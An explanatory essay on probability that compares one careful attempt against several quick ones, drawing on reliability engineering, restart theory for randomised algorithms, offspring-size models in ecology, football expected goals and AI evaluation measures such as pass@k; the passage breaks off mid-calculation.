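# One careful attempt or many quick ones: choosing between reliability and repetition under uncertainty

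## The choice and what it depends on

An agent with limited time can often make either one careful attempt at a task or several quick ones, each less likely to succeed. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Engineers face this choice when they decide between one expensive part and several cheap spares, and developers of AI systems face it when they decide how much computation to use for each answer. The calculations come from probability theory and most are short, but finding out which one fits a given case takes more care.

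The choice between one careful attempt and several quick ones depends on how successes and failures count, as well as on each attempt's chance of success. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes for a task. A careful attempt takes the full hour and succeeds with probability 0.90. A quick attempt takes 10 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.35, so the agent has time for six, which we assume succeed or fail independently. If the agent needs only one success, six quick attempts are slightly better, with a probability of about 0.92 of producing at least one. If the agent is paid for each success, they are also better, averaging 2.1 successes compared with 0.9 for the careful attempt. But if a single failure ruins the whole, the careful attempt is far better, because the probability that all six quick attempts succeed is about 0.002.

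### Terms

An attempt is one complete try at a task, and it either succeeds or fails. This definition leaves out partial success, so for work that can be half good, such as an essay, someone has to set a pass mark first.

Accuracy, written p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. An accuracy of 0.35 means that about 35 in every 100 similar attempts succeed in the long run. Accuracy describes a way of working on a certain kind of task, since any one attempt either succeeds or fails.

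The running example assumes that more time improves accuracy. That is usually reasonable, but records of past work can show the opposite. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), a theoretical paper on how long people deliberate before they choose, defines a speed-accuracy tradeoff as the case in which the probability of the right choice rises with decision time. It cites experiments in which slower decisions were less accurate under normal conditions, and the tradeoff appeared when subjects had an incentive to be fast. One likely reason slower decisions were less accurate is that people stop early when they already feel sure. So an agent that estimates the accuracy of quick work from the tasks it happened to finish quickly will probably get too high a figure, because those were the easy ones. For a fair comparison, 0.35 and 0.90 have to come from the same kind of task,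 with the time fixed in advance.

The budget is the total time or money available for all attempts, here 60 minutes. Start-up cost is the part of it that every attempt uses up however quick it is, such as the time spent opening the files, heating the oven or walking to the door. Suppose that 4 of the 10 minutes in a quick attempt are start-up and 6 are work. If an agent halves the work to 3 minutes, each attempt takes 7 minutes, and the hour holds eight attempts rather than the twelve it would hold if start-up were halved too. Even if the attempts involved no work at all, the hour would hold only fifteen.

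Two attempts are independent when the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Coin tosses are independent, but two cakes from the same faulty recipe are not, because whatever spoiled the first will probably spoil the second. Dependence can also help. If exactly one of six keys fits a door, a randomly chosen key has a one-in-six chance of opening it. Setting aside each wrong key improves the odds for the rest, and the door is certain to open within six tries. Six independent tries, each with a one-in-six chance, would produce at least one success only about two times in three.

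### The chance of at least one success

Adding the chances of the separate attempts does not give the chance of at least one success, because the sum counts an hour with two successes twice and an hour with three successes three times. Here the sum is six times 0.35, or 2.10, and no probability exceeds 1.

The way round this is to calculate the chance of failure. "At least one success" covers a great many outcomes (only the first attempt works, only the fourth, the second and the fifth, and so on), whereas its opposite is a single outcome: every attempt fails. A quick attempt fails with probability 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If attempts are independent, the second fails in 65 per cent of the cases in which the first has failed, so both fail with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. Each further attempt multiplies the figure by 0.65 again. After six attempts about 0.075 remains, and in all other cases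 at least one attempt has succeeded, which gives 1 − 0.075 = 0.925. For n independent attempts, each with accuracy p:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Every added attempt contributes less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the earlier ones have failed. In the example the first quick attempt contributes 35 percentage points and the sixth about 4. Five quick attempts reach 0.88, below the careful attempt's 0.90, and the sixth carries them past it. The lead is thin, and an agent that loses one of its six attempts to start-up cost loses the lead as well. (The accuracy at which the two plans tie is the break-even point.)

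The formula has also been used outside engineering. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) used it to re-examine an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. The experimenter, Shaw, had given three puzzles (two river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi) to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. She attributed the groups' better results to the interaction among their members. Lorge and Solomon used the formula with n = 4 to calculate how well the groups would have done without useful interaction, if a group solved a puzzle whenever at least one of its members could have solved it alone.

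On the first puzzle, 3 of the 21 individuals succeeded, a p of 0.14. The formula then gives 0.46 for groups of four, and three of the five groups solved the puzzle. On the third, 2 of the 21 individuals succeeded, the formula gives 0.33, and two of the five groups solved it. With so few groups, chance could easily account for both gaps. No individual solved the second puzzle, so the formula gives zero, yet three groups solved it, and Lorge and Solomon rejected the model for this puzzle. But an estimate of zero from 21 people is unreliable, because if one student in twenty could solve the puzzle, all 21 would still fail about a third of the time. The groups did better than the formula predicts on all three puzzles, so working in a group may provide more than several separate chances at a solution.

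### Three success rules

A success rule states how the results of separate attempts combine into an outcome.

Someone trying unlabelled keys in a locked door needs only one that fits, and each wrong key wastes only a few seconds. Because one success is enough, if the attempts are independent, the chance of success is the one just derived.

By contrast, a worker who sorts parcels might earn a fixed sum for each one placed in the right bin. Each attempt is scored separately, and every success adds to the total. The average number of successes in n attempts, each with probability p of success, is n × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. Over a long run, the natural measure is the reward rate, the average gain per unit of time.

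To land an aircraft, the crew must lower the wheels, reduce speed, line up with the runway and touch down. Every step must succeed, since a good approach does not make up for wheels that stayed up. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. The agent cannot choose n here because the task determines the number of steps, and adding a step can only lower the chance of success. Six steps at 0.90 each all succeed with a probability of 0.53, while six at 0.35 all succeed about twice in a thousand tries. An agent with one hour for six steps has ten minutes for each, but six careful steps would take six hours.

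For quick attempts with p = 0.35, the three rules give:

| Quick attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 0.002 |

Several fields have arrived at much the same division. In reliability engineering, a series system fails as soon as one component fails, and a parallel system works as long as any component works. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds the "r out of n" model, in which at least r of n identical components must work. NIST notes that this is the parallel system when r = 1 and the series system when r = n. The values in between are useful for tasks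 that need, say, two successes. Requiring three successes instead of two roughly halves the probability that six quick attempts will be enough, from 0.68 to 0.35.

Psychologists who study groups sort tasks by how members' contributions combine. The University of Oregon's *Task performance*, a teaching summary, lists several types, including additive tasks, where contributions add up; disjunctive tasks, where the group should do as well as its best member; and conjunctive tasks, where the worst member sets the result. According to the summary, the group has to recognise who its best member is to do that well on a disjunctive task.

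Researchers who test AI systems use matching measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets out the average success rate over repeated runs, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) and the probability that all k succeed (pass^k). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a system that rebooks flights and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Its chance of at least one success in three tries is about 97 per cent, and its chance of handling three requests in a row successfully is 34.3 per cent. The first figure matters to a traveller who can choose from three proposed bookings, and the second to an airline that lets the system act unsupervised.

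Real tasks can mix the rules. Lorge and Solomon suggested that Shaw's puzzles had stages, and that a group could solve a puzzle if it had someone able to complete each stage, even if no member could solve the whole. One success is then enough within a stage, but all stages must succeed. If 30 per cent of people can complete each of two stages, a group of four completes one stage with a probability of 0.76 and both with a probability of 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. For the first puzzle, this is much closer to the observed 0.60 than the earlier 0.46. However, Lorge and Solomon chose the 30 per cent knowing the observed result, so the match makes their idea plausible but doesn't test it.

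### The questions to ask

The success rule alone does not determine whether to make repeated attempts or longer ones. Three recent studies compare the two in AI systems, mostly on programming problems, with different results. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, found that repeated independent attempts at 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces were consistently more accurate than longer, agent-based reasoning at the same cost. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight attempts without extended reasoning against one attempt with it, on three sets of coding problems. On one set, the eight attempts came within 0.2 percentage points of the single attempt in less than half the time. On another, the single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster. On the third, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took a similar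 time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed amount of computation among one, two, five or ten independent runs. Dividing it helped only once each run had enough computation to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from dividing it.

An agent will do better if it works through six questions about its own case in order, because the early answers determine which formula applies, and refining the inputs to the wrong formula is of little use.

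1. Which success rule holds? The same six attempts gave 0.92, 2.1 and 0.002 above, and no plausible error in estimating p is as large as the difference between those rules.

2. Are the failures independent? Shaw's groups consisted of different students whom she had assigned at random. One student who tries the same puzzle four times brings the same blind spot to every try, and the formula for at least one success may then promise far too much.

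3. Can the agent recognise a success? A key turns or it does not, but a wrong diagnosis can look just like a right one. On one set of problems in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, models without extended reasoning often produced a correct program and then failed to select it: the share of tasks with a correct program among the attempts was 12.5 points higher than the share answered correctly. With extended reasoning the gap was 3.4 points.

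4. What does a failure cost? In the running example a failed quick attempt costs ten minutes. A wrong passcode may lock the phone, and a failed repair may leave the machine worse than before.

5. Is the goal stated correctly? Both 0.90 and 0.35 measure success at the target as somebody wrote it down, and that person may have wanted something slightly different.

6. May something cut the work short? The example gives the agent a full hour. A deadline that moves forward, a power failure or a supervisor who stops the work could take part of that hour away, and the agent may not know beforehand how much.

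## When one success is enough

In the simplest version of the running example, the agent needs one success, the attempts are independent, the only loss from a failure is the time spent on it, and the agent knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The probability of at least one success is then 0.925 with six quick attempts, slightly higher than the 0.90 with one careful attempt. This section covers how much that result depends on the particular numbers, and then how long each attempt should be if the agent can choose any length.

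### The break-even accuracy

The two plans tie when six quick attempts all fail with probability 0.10, which is the careful attempt's chance of failure. So (1 − p)^6 = 0.10. The sixth root of 0.10 is 0.681, which makes the break-even accuracy 0.319. In general, if the careful attempt succeeds with probability P and the agent has time for n quick ones:

break-even accuracy = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

With time for five quick attempts, each must have a 0.369 chance of success to match one careful attempt at 0.90. With time for twelve, the required chance falls to 0.175. It is always higher than P divided by n. For example, six attempts at 0.15 each (a sixth of 0.90) would give only a 0.62 chance of at least one success.

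The estimate of 0.35 is only three percentage points above break-even, and an agent would need a long record to be sure of a gap that small. After 100 recorded quick attempts, the standard error of the estimate is still nearly five points, and the agent would need more than 900 attempts to bring two standard errors down to the size of the gap. However, a wrong choice this close to break-even does little harm. If the true accuracy were 0.30, six quick attempts would still succeed with probability 0.88, so an agent that wrongly chose them would reduce its chance of success by about two points.

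Quick attempts also let the agent stop at the first success. It would work for 26 minutes on average, including the times when all six attempts fail, whereas the careful attempt always takes 60. An agent with other uses for its time might reasonably prefer the quick attempts even when, together, they are slightly less likely to succeed.

### How long to make each attempt

So far the agent has chosen between two attempt lengths. Suppose it can instead choose any working time t, which gives each attempt an accuracy of p(t), and that every attempt also needs a start-up time c. A time budget B then allows B/(t + c) attempts, if we ignore for now that the number has to be whole.

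Chances of failure multiply, which makes them awkward to compare across attempts of different lengths. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Define

L(t) = −ln(1 − p(t))

where ln is the natural logarithm. An attempt that cannot succeed has L = 0, and every additional 0.69 halves the chance of failure. The L values of independent attempts add up, and if their total is S, the chance that all of them fail is e^(−S). The total for the whole budget is B × L(t)/(t + c). Since B is fixed, the agent should choose the t that makes

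L(t)/(t + c)

as large as possible. This is the amount of L that the agent gets for each minute, start-up included. In the running example a quick attempt has L = 0.431, or 0.0431 a minute over its ten minutes. The careful attempt has L = 2.303, or 0.0384 a minute over its sixty.

In most cases, the shape of L determines whether the agent should make one long attempt or many short ones. Assume first that attempts need no start-up time and that an attempt of zero length has no chance of success, so L(0) = 0. If L is convex, each further minute adds more to it than the last, so an attempt of length B/n has less than one nth of the L of an attempt of length B. The n short attempts therefore have a lower total L than the long one, and the agent should make a single long attempt. If L is concave, each further minute adds less than the last, and many short attempts are better. If L is proportional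 to t, splitting the time makes no difference.

This applies to L, not to accuracy. Accuracy nearly always shows diminishing returns, if only because it cannot exceed 1, even when short attempts are no better. For example, the accuracy p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is a constant, rises more and more slowly, but its L is exactly t/τ, so long and short attempts tie. A more useful test is whether doubling the time squares the chance of failure. If a ten-minute attempt fails with probability 0.65, a twenty-minute attempt must fail with probability of at most about 0.42 to do as well as two ten-minute attempts.

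The effect of splitting a budget depends on the shape of L. Suppose L(t) = (t/τ)^k, where τ is now the working time at which L reaches 1 (an accuracy of 0.63) and k sets the shape. Suppose also that there is no start-up cost, and that a budget which gives one long attempt a 0.90 probability of success is divided equally among four short ones. The chance of at least one success stays at 0.90 if k = 1, rises to 0.99 if k = 0.5, and falls to 0.44 if k = 2. In the last case, most of the long attempt's value comes from its final stretch, which none of the short attempts reaches.

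When k is below 1 and start-up is free, shorter attempts are always better, without limit. This is absurd in practice, and start-up cost is what prevents it. Setting the derivative of L(t)/(t + c) to zero gives L′(t) = L(t)/(t + c), which for this family means a best working time of

t = kc/(1 − k)

The running example can be fitted to such a curve. Suppose, as before, that 4 minutes of every attempt are start-up, so that a quick attempt contains 6 minutes of work and the careful one 56. The curve that passes through 0.35 at 6 minutes and 0.90 at 56 has k = 0.75, and the formula gives a best working time of 12 minutes, or 16 with start-up. An hour does not hold a whole number of such attempts, so it is simplest to compare equal divisions of the hour:

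| Attempts in the hour | Minutes of work in each | Accuracy of each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.73 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.934 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.931 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.849 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.740 |

Four attempts of a quarter of an hour each would do better than either of the original plans, though only by about one point over the six quick ones. The agent would do well with any number of attempts from two to six, but with ten or more it would spend most of the hour on start-up. Only two points on the curve are known, and a different curve through them would put the best attempt length somewhere else.

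If L is convex or proportional to t, a start-up cost strengthens the case for one long attempt. Many real tasks are probably convex at first and concave later, because nothing works until the agent has understood the problem, then progress is fast, then it slows. Attempts should then be long enough to get past the slow beginning and not much longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that dividing a fixed amount of computation helped only once each run had enough to make progress, which is what such a curve would produce.

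### The same expected successes, spread more thinly

Six quick attempts are the better choice in the running example partly because they produce 2.1 successes on average, compared with 0.9 for the careful attempt. This advantage disappears if the expected number of successes is the same however the agent divides its effort, so that doubling the number of attempts halves each one's chance of success. In that case, fewer, more reliable attempts always make at least one success more likely.

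| Attempts | Accuracy of each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The proof is short. Write m for the fixed number of expected successes, so that n = m/p. The total L of all the attempts is n × −ln(1 − p), or m × −ln(1 − p)/p. The logarithm has the series

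−ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

and dividing by p leaves 1 + p/2 + p²/3 + …, which grows as p grows. Higher accuracy therefore means a larger total and a smaller chance that everything fails. As the attempts become more numerous and less accurate, the chance of at least one success sinks towards 1 − e^(−m), which is 0.59 when m = 0.9.

The reason is duplication. One attempt can never succeed twice, so all of its 0.9 expected successes go towards having at least one. Nine poor attempts sometimes produce two or three successes in the same hour, and since the average is fixed, other hours have to go without. (This is a special case of the rule for L. If accuracy is proportional to time, L is convex.)

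Football analysts know this effect well. They measure a team's chances by its expected goals, the sum of the estimated probabilities that each shot becomes a goal. William (2020), in *When Quantity Beats Quality*, compared two imaginary teams with 2 expected goals each. One takes 15 shots, each with a 0.133 chance of going in, and the other takes 3 shots, each with a 0.667 chance. The team with 15 shots fails to score in 11.7 per cent of matches, and the team with 3 shots in 3.7 per cent. When they play each other, the team with 3 shots wins 39.8 per cent of the time and the other team 35.1 per cent. In an earlier simulation in *Exploring Variance in Expected Goals*, the team with better shots also did better, averaging 1.42 league points a game against 1.34.

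The chances can differ in quality. Soccermatics' *Calculating match outcomes*, a teaching page on football mathematics, gives one team nine chances with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.2, which again add up to 0.9 expected goals. That team scores at least once with probability 0.619, slightly more than the 0.613 for nine chances of exactly 0.1, because more of the total now comes from the better chances. The team is still the slight underdog against one with fewer total expected goals.

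In football, though, one success isn't always enough, because a team has to score more than its opponent. This matters most for the weaker side. In the second part of his analysis, William gave the stronger team twice the weaker team's expected goals and varied the number of shots that made up the weaker team's total. When the weaker team had at least 1 expected goal and the stronger team at least 2, the weaker team did better with many poor shots than with a few good ones. Taking more than eight shots instead of three earned it up to about 0.1 extra points a game.

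The spread of results explains this. With 2 expected goals, the number of goals has a standard deviation of 1.3 for the team with 15 shots and 0.8 for the team with 3. A team with 3 shots cannot score four goals, whereas a team with 15 scores four or more in 12.9 per cent of matches. Against an opponent likely to score four, those matches outweigh the extra ones in which the team with 15 shots doesn't score at all, because it would probably have lost them anyway. The preference for concentration therefore applies only when a single success secures the result. An agent that is behind and needs several successes at once may want the more variable plan.

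The gain is small compared with what the weaker team could gain by playing cautiously. According to William, a cautious match with 0.5 expected goals against 1 would earn it 0.4 to 0.5 points more than an open one with 2 against 4. He also warned that his results do not show that weak teams should shoot from a distance. The results hold only if a team can create chances worth 0.1 expected goals twice as often as chances worth 0.2, which depends on how the opponent defends. A crowded penalty area may make the better chances much more than twice as hard to create, while a defence that presses far forward may make them less than twice as hard.

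All these calculations treat shots as independent. *Beyond Expected Goals* (2025) points out that this inflates the totals when a team has several rebounds in quick succession. Three rebounds at 0.4 each add up to 1.2 expected goals, though the possession can produce at most one. The section on shared error covers the opposite error, which comes from treating attempts with a common cause of failure as independent.

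### Restarting a process of random duration

Some attempts have no fixed length. For example, a computer program may search from a random starting point until it finds a solution, which takes longer on some runs than on others. The agent then chooses a cut-off time, after which it abandons the run and starts a new one. The cut-off here depends only on elapsed time. A later section covers abandoning an attempt because it looks likely to fail.

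Suppose a program finishes in 5 minutes from half of its starting points and in 100 minutes from the other half. Left alone, it takes 52.5 minutes on average. With a cut-off at 6 minutes, half the runs succeed after 5 minutes and the other half stop at 6, so the average run takes 5.5 minutes. The agent needs two runs on average, which makes 11 minutes. A badly chosen cut-off is worse than none. At 90 minutes the agent sits through nearly all of each long run and then throws it away, and the average rises to 95 minutes. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, give the general formula. If T is the time an uninterrupted run would take and R the time of the restart:

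average time to finish = average of the smaller of T and R ÷ probability that T is less than R

They also show that restarting after a well-chosen fixed time is at least as good as restarting at random times. The expected time under a random cut-off is a weighted average of the expected times under each possible fixed cut-off, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

An agent that doesn't know how running times vary needs some way of telling whether restarts would help. The best-known condition compares the mean μ of the running time with its standard deviation σ. Pal and Reuveni derive it by adding restarts at random moments, at a very low rate r. The average time then becomes approximately

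μ + ½(μ² − σ²)r

so rare restarts shorten it if σ is larger than μ and lengthen it if σ is smaller.

A restart at a random moment is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, because long runs take up more of the time. If run times have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interrupted run would have had an average of (μ² + σ²)/2μ left, while a fresh run takes μ on average. The fresh run is therefore shorter on average exactly when σ exceeds μ. Suppose one run in ten takes 200 minutes and the rest take 5. The mean is 24.5 minutes and the standard deviation is 58.5. At a random moment, the current run has an average of 82 minutes left, compared with 24.5 for a fresh run, so it is better to restart.

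Restarts can still help when a process fails this test. In the first example, with runs of 5 and 100 minutes, the standard deviation is 47.5, which is less than the mean of 52.5. Rare random restarts would slightly lengthen the average time, yet a cut-off at 6 minutes shortens it by about four-fifths. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* (2025), which applies restarts to simulations of molecules, makes clear that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. According to *Mean-performance of Sharp Restart II* (2021), some fixed cut-offs help when the standard deviation is larger than the mean, some harm when it is smaller, and the same process can have cut-offs of both kinds.

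*Have you tried turning it off and on again?* also recommends the condition because a few sample runs are enough to estimate σ and μ. That seems optimistic when long runs are rare, and processes with rare long runs are often the ones that most need restarts. If one run in ten takes 200 minutes and the rest take 5, five sample runs will all finish in 5 minutes with probability 0.59. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the agent would conclude that it had nothing to gain from restarting.

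What should an agent do if it knows nothing about the running times at all? Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman answered this in 1993, in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. A Las Vegas algorithm is a program whose answer is always correct but whose running time is random. If the distribution of running times is known, the best plan is to use the same cut-off every time. If it is unknown, they proposed a fixed schedule of cut-offs, in whatever unit of time suits the task:

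1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the schedule has completed two runs of the same length, it adds one run of twice that length. Short runs are therefore more common than long ones, and each length receives roughly the same total time. Whatever the right cut-off is, the schedule soon includes a run close to that length and keeps repeating it.

The schedule takes only modestly longer than the best average time that full knowledge would allow. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) calls that best time ℓ and gives the schedule's time as of the order of ℓ log ℓ. Its abstract describes ℓ as of the order of the smallest ratio of a length of time to the probability of finishing within it. In the first example, this ratio is 5/0.5 = 10 for short runs and 100/1 = 100 for long ones. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*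 (2025), which uses these schedules in programs that plan robots' movements, notes that Luby and his colleagues proved that no schedule can improve on the ℓ log ℓ bound in the worst case.

This theory usually leaves out start-up time. In *Optimal stochastic restart renders fluctuations in first passage times universal* (2015), Reuveni added a random delay before every new run. If each run in the first example needed 4 minutes of start-up, the strategy with a 6-minute cut-off would average 19 minutes instead of 11, still far below the 56.5 minutes of an uninterrupted run including start-up. With a larger delay the agent should restart less often, for the same reason that a larger c made longer attempts better above.

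If p(t) is the probability that a run has finished by time t, then the slope of L at t is the rate at which runs that have lasted that long are finishing. When this rate falls as the run goes on, L is concave, and a long-running attempt is a worse prospect than a new one. When the rate rises, the agent should let the run continue. When the rate is constant, a run that has lasted an hour has the same prospects as a new one, so free restarts make no difference.

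Restart theory minimises the average time to a success, with no deadline, and this measure favours quick attempts more than the earlier calculations do. In the running example, an agent that kept making quick attempts would wait an average of 10/0.35, or about 29 minutes, for a success, compared with 60/0.90, or about 67 minutes, with careful attempts. A quick attempt would need an accuracy of only 0.15 to tie, compared with 0.319 when the agent has a single hour.

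### Offspring size and number

Animals and plants face a version of the same problem. A parent has limited resources for reproduction and can produce a few large offspring, which are each more likely to survive, or many small ones. Smith and Fretwell published the standard model in 1974, and the textbook *Models in Evolutionary Ecology* works through it.

Let T be the parent's total resources, x the amount each offspring receives and s(x) the probability that an offspring survives. The parent has T/x offspring, so the average number of survivors, which the model uses as its measure of fitness, is

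T × s(x)/x

An offspring cannot survive if x is below some minimum x₀. Above x₀, its chance of survival, s(x), rises with x, but by less and less. The best x satisfies s′(x) = s(x)/x.

This condition can be shown on a graph of s against x. A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has slope s(x)/x, so the steepest such line meets the curve at the best x. To find that line, we can rotate a line through the origin downwards from the vertical axis until it first touches the curve, where it is a tangent. *Life History Notes* (2019), a set of university teaching notes, derives the same result algebraically by comparing the condition for the best x with the equation of a line. The tangent at the best x crosses the vertical axis at height s(x) − x × s′(x), and the condition makes that height zero, so the tangent passes through the origin.

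We can use the same drawing to solve the earlier problem of how long to make each attempt. If we plot L against working time and draw the tangent from a point c minutes to the left of the origin, the tangent touches the curve at the best t and has slope L(t)/(t + c). When the start-up time c is longer, the tangent starts further left and touches the curve further right, so each attempt should be longer.

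T multiplies the whole expression, so it drops out of the condition for the best x. The model therefore predicts that a parent with more resources should have more offspring, not larger ones. Likewise, an agent with two hours instead of one should make twice as many attempts of the same length, apart from rounding. *Models in Evolutionary Ecology* suggests that this may be why many plant species produce seeds of nearly uniform size, whatever the size of the parent plant. People once used some of these seeds as units of measure because they were so uniform.

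Other species do not fit this pattern. Red deer hinds from heavier cohorts, which presumably had better food while growing up, bear heavier calves. *Maternal Size and Age Shape Offspring Size in a Live-Bearing Fish* notes that researchers have also linked offspring size to the mother's size or age in invertebrates, fish and birds, though the importance of these effects is disputed. Comparisons between species also often fail to support the assumption that a parent must trade the number of offspring against their size in exact proportion. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) attributes this to differences in the resources available to species of different sizes, and reports the predicted relationship in mammals after correcting for those differences.

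One way to repair the model is to let offspring compete. *Models in Evolutionary Ecology* assumes that each offspring wastes a fixed amount of resources on conflict with each sibling, so total waste grows roughly with the square of the number of offspring. The best size then increases with T. In the book's example, a parent with 20 units of resources should give each offspring 2 units if there is no rivalry and about 6 if there is. The book warns that a model can fit the data on deer and still be wrong about the cause. There is good reason to doubt that rivalry is the cause here, since red deer usually bear one calf at a time. The idea is still useful for agents in general. If attempts interfere with each other, as they might when several people edit the same document, part of a larger budget should go into making each attempt better, with the rest going into more attempts.

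The model counts survivors, so it answers a slightly different question from the rest of this section. The difference can reverse the advice. Take one of the survival curves that the textbook sets as an exercise, s(x) = 1 − e^(−(x − 1)) for x above 1, and a parent with 6 units of resources whose offspring live or die independently:

| Offspring | Resources for each | Chance that each survives | Average number of survivors | Chance of at least one survivor |
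|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.865 | 1.73 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.632 | 1.90 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.181 | 0.91 | 0.632 |

Three offspring produce the most survivors on average, but a parent that needed only one survivor should have one offspring, even though this would cut its average number of survivors by nearly half. On this curve L is x − 1, so the first unit given to each offspring adds nothing to L and every unit after it adds the same amount. Each additional offspring therefore uses up another first unit and gains nothing in return.

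## When every attempt is scored

A worker who earns a fixed sum for each correctly sorted parcel gains as much from the hundredth success as from the first. Extra successes, which were useless when one was enough, now count in full. Over a long run, the worker should choose the way of working with the highest reward rate:

reward rate = average gain per attempt ÷ average time per attempt

In the running example, quick attempts produce 2.1 successes an hour and careful attempts 0.9. Over 100 hours of independent attempts, quick work would typically produce 210 successes, give or take about 12, and careful work 90, give or take 3. Chance matters so little at this scale that the agent can compare averages.

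The formula divides one average by another, which is not the same as averaging the rates of separate attempts. Suppose half the quick attempts take 5 minutes and half take 15, all with an accuracy of 0.35. The short ones produce 4.2 successes an hour and the long ones 1.4, so the average of the two rates is 2.8. But the agent spends three-quarters of its time on the long attempts, so its actual rate is 2.1 successes an hour.

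### The length of a scored attempt

When every attempt is scored, the best working time is the one that maximizes p(t)/(t + c), instead of L(t)/(t + c), which applied when one success was enough. L can rise without limit, whereas p levels off at 1, so the best working time is never longer than under the earlier rule and is usually shorter. On the curve fitted to the running example, with 4 minutes of start-up, it falls from 12 minutes to about 6, which happens to be the length of the original quick attempt.

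So far we have assumed that a failure only takes up time. In the last column of this table, each failure also loses as much as a success earns.

| Attempts in the hour | Minutes of work in each | Average number of successes | Average successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.97 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.10 | −1.80 |
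| 10 | 2 | 1.72 | −6.56 |

With this penalty, the best plan changes from six attempts to two, and six attempts are worse than doing nothing. A much smaller penalty is enough to make one careful attempt better than six quick ones. If a failure loses a fraction f of what a success earns, six quick attempts earn 2.1 − 3.9f on average and the careful attempt earns 0.9 − 0.1f. The careful attempt is therefore better when f is above 0.32, or about a third.

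(A penalty of this kind takes off a fixed number of points and leaves the next attempt unaffected. Failures that do lasting harm need a different calculation, as do choices that an agent makes only once.)

### Deciding from a few samples

A decision can also be a scored attempt, where the work is the thinking that goes into it. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this idea to explain a puzzle in psychology. When researchers told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time, the median answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times. But individual answers varied about as widely as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and answered from those. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people do not reason by the rules of probability. Vul and colleagues asked how many cakes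 a person should think of, given that each one takes time.

In their model, an agent chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or by the tunnel. The agent's experience supports some probability p that the bridge is quicker. The agent can't calculate p, because that would mean weighing every possible state of the traffic. But it can imagine one state at a time, and states come to mind in proportion to their probability. Each imagined state is a sample that favours one route. The agent draws k samples and takes the route that most of them favour.

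Suppose the bridge is quicker with probability p = 0.7. A single sample favours the bridge 70 per cent of the time, so the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples raise this to 0.61. An agent that knew p would always take the bridge and be right with probability 0.70. If p were 0.5, no number of samples would help, and if p were 1, a single sample would be enough.

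The agent doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all its possible values, treating each as equally likely (a uniform prior). Every possible split of the samples is then equally likely, and an action favoured by j of the k samples is right with probability (j + 1)/(k + 2). With one sample, the favoured action is right with probability 2/3. Three samples split three to nil or two to one equally often. The favoured action is right with probability 4/5 in the first case and 3/5 in the second, which averages 0.70. Adding only a second sample doesn't improve accuracy, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so only odd numbers of samples need considering.

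Even with unlimited samples, the agent would be right only three-quarters of the time, because the likelier action is itself sometimes wrong. Guessing is right half the time, so sampling can add at most 25 percentage points of accuracy, and the first sample provides two-thirds of that gain.

Each sample also takes time. The agent then needs more time, called the action time, to carry out its choice and reach the next decision. The action time is the same however many samples the agent takes. If r is the action time divided by the time one sample takes, a decision based on k samples takes as long as r + k samples.

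Suppose first that errors cost as much as successes earn. The average gain from a decision is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, which is 1/3 with one sample and 2/5 with three. Three samples have the higher reward rate when

(2/5)/(r + 3) > (1/3)/(r + 1)

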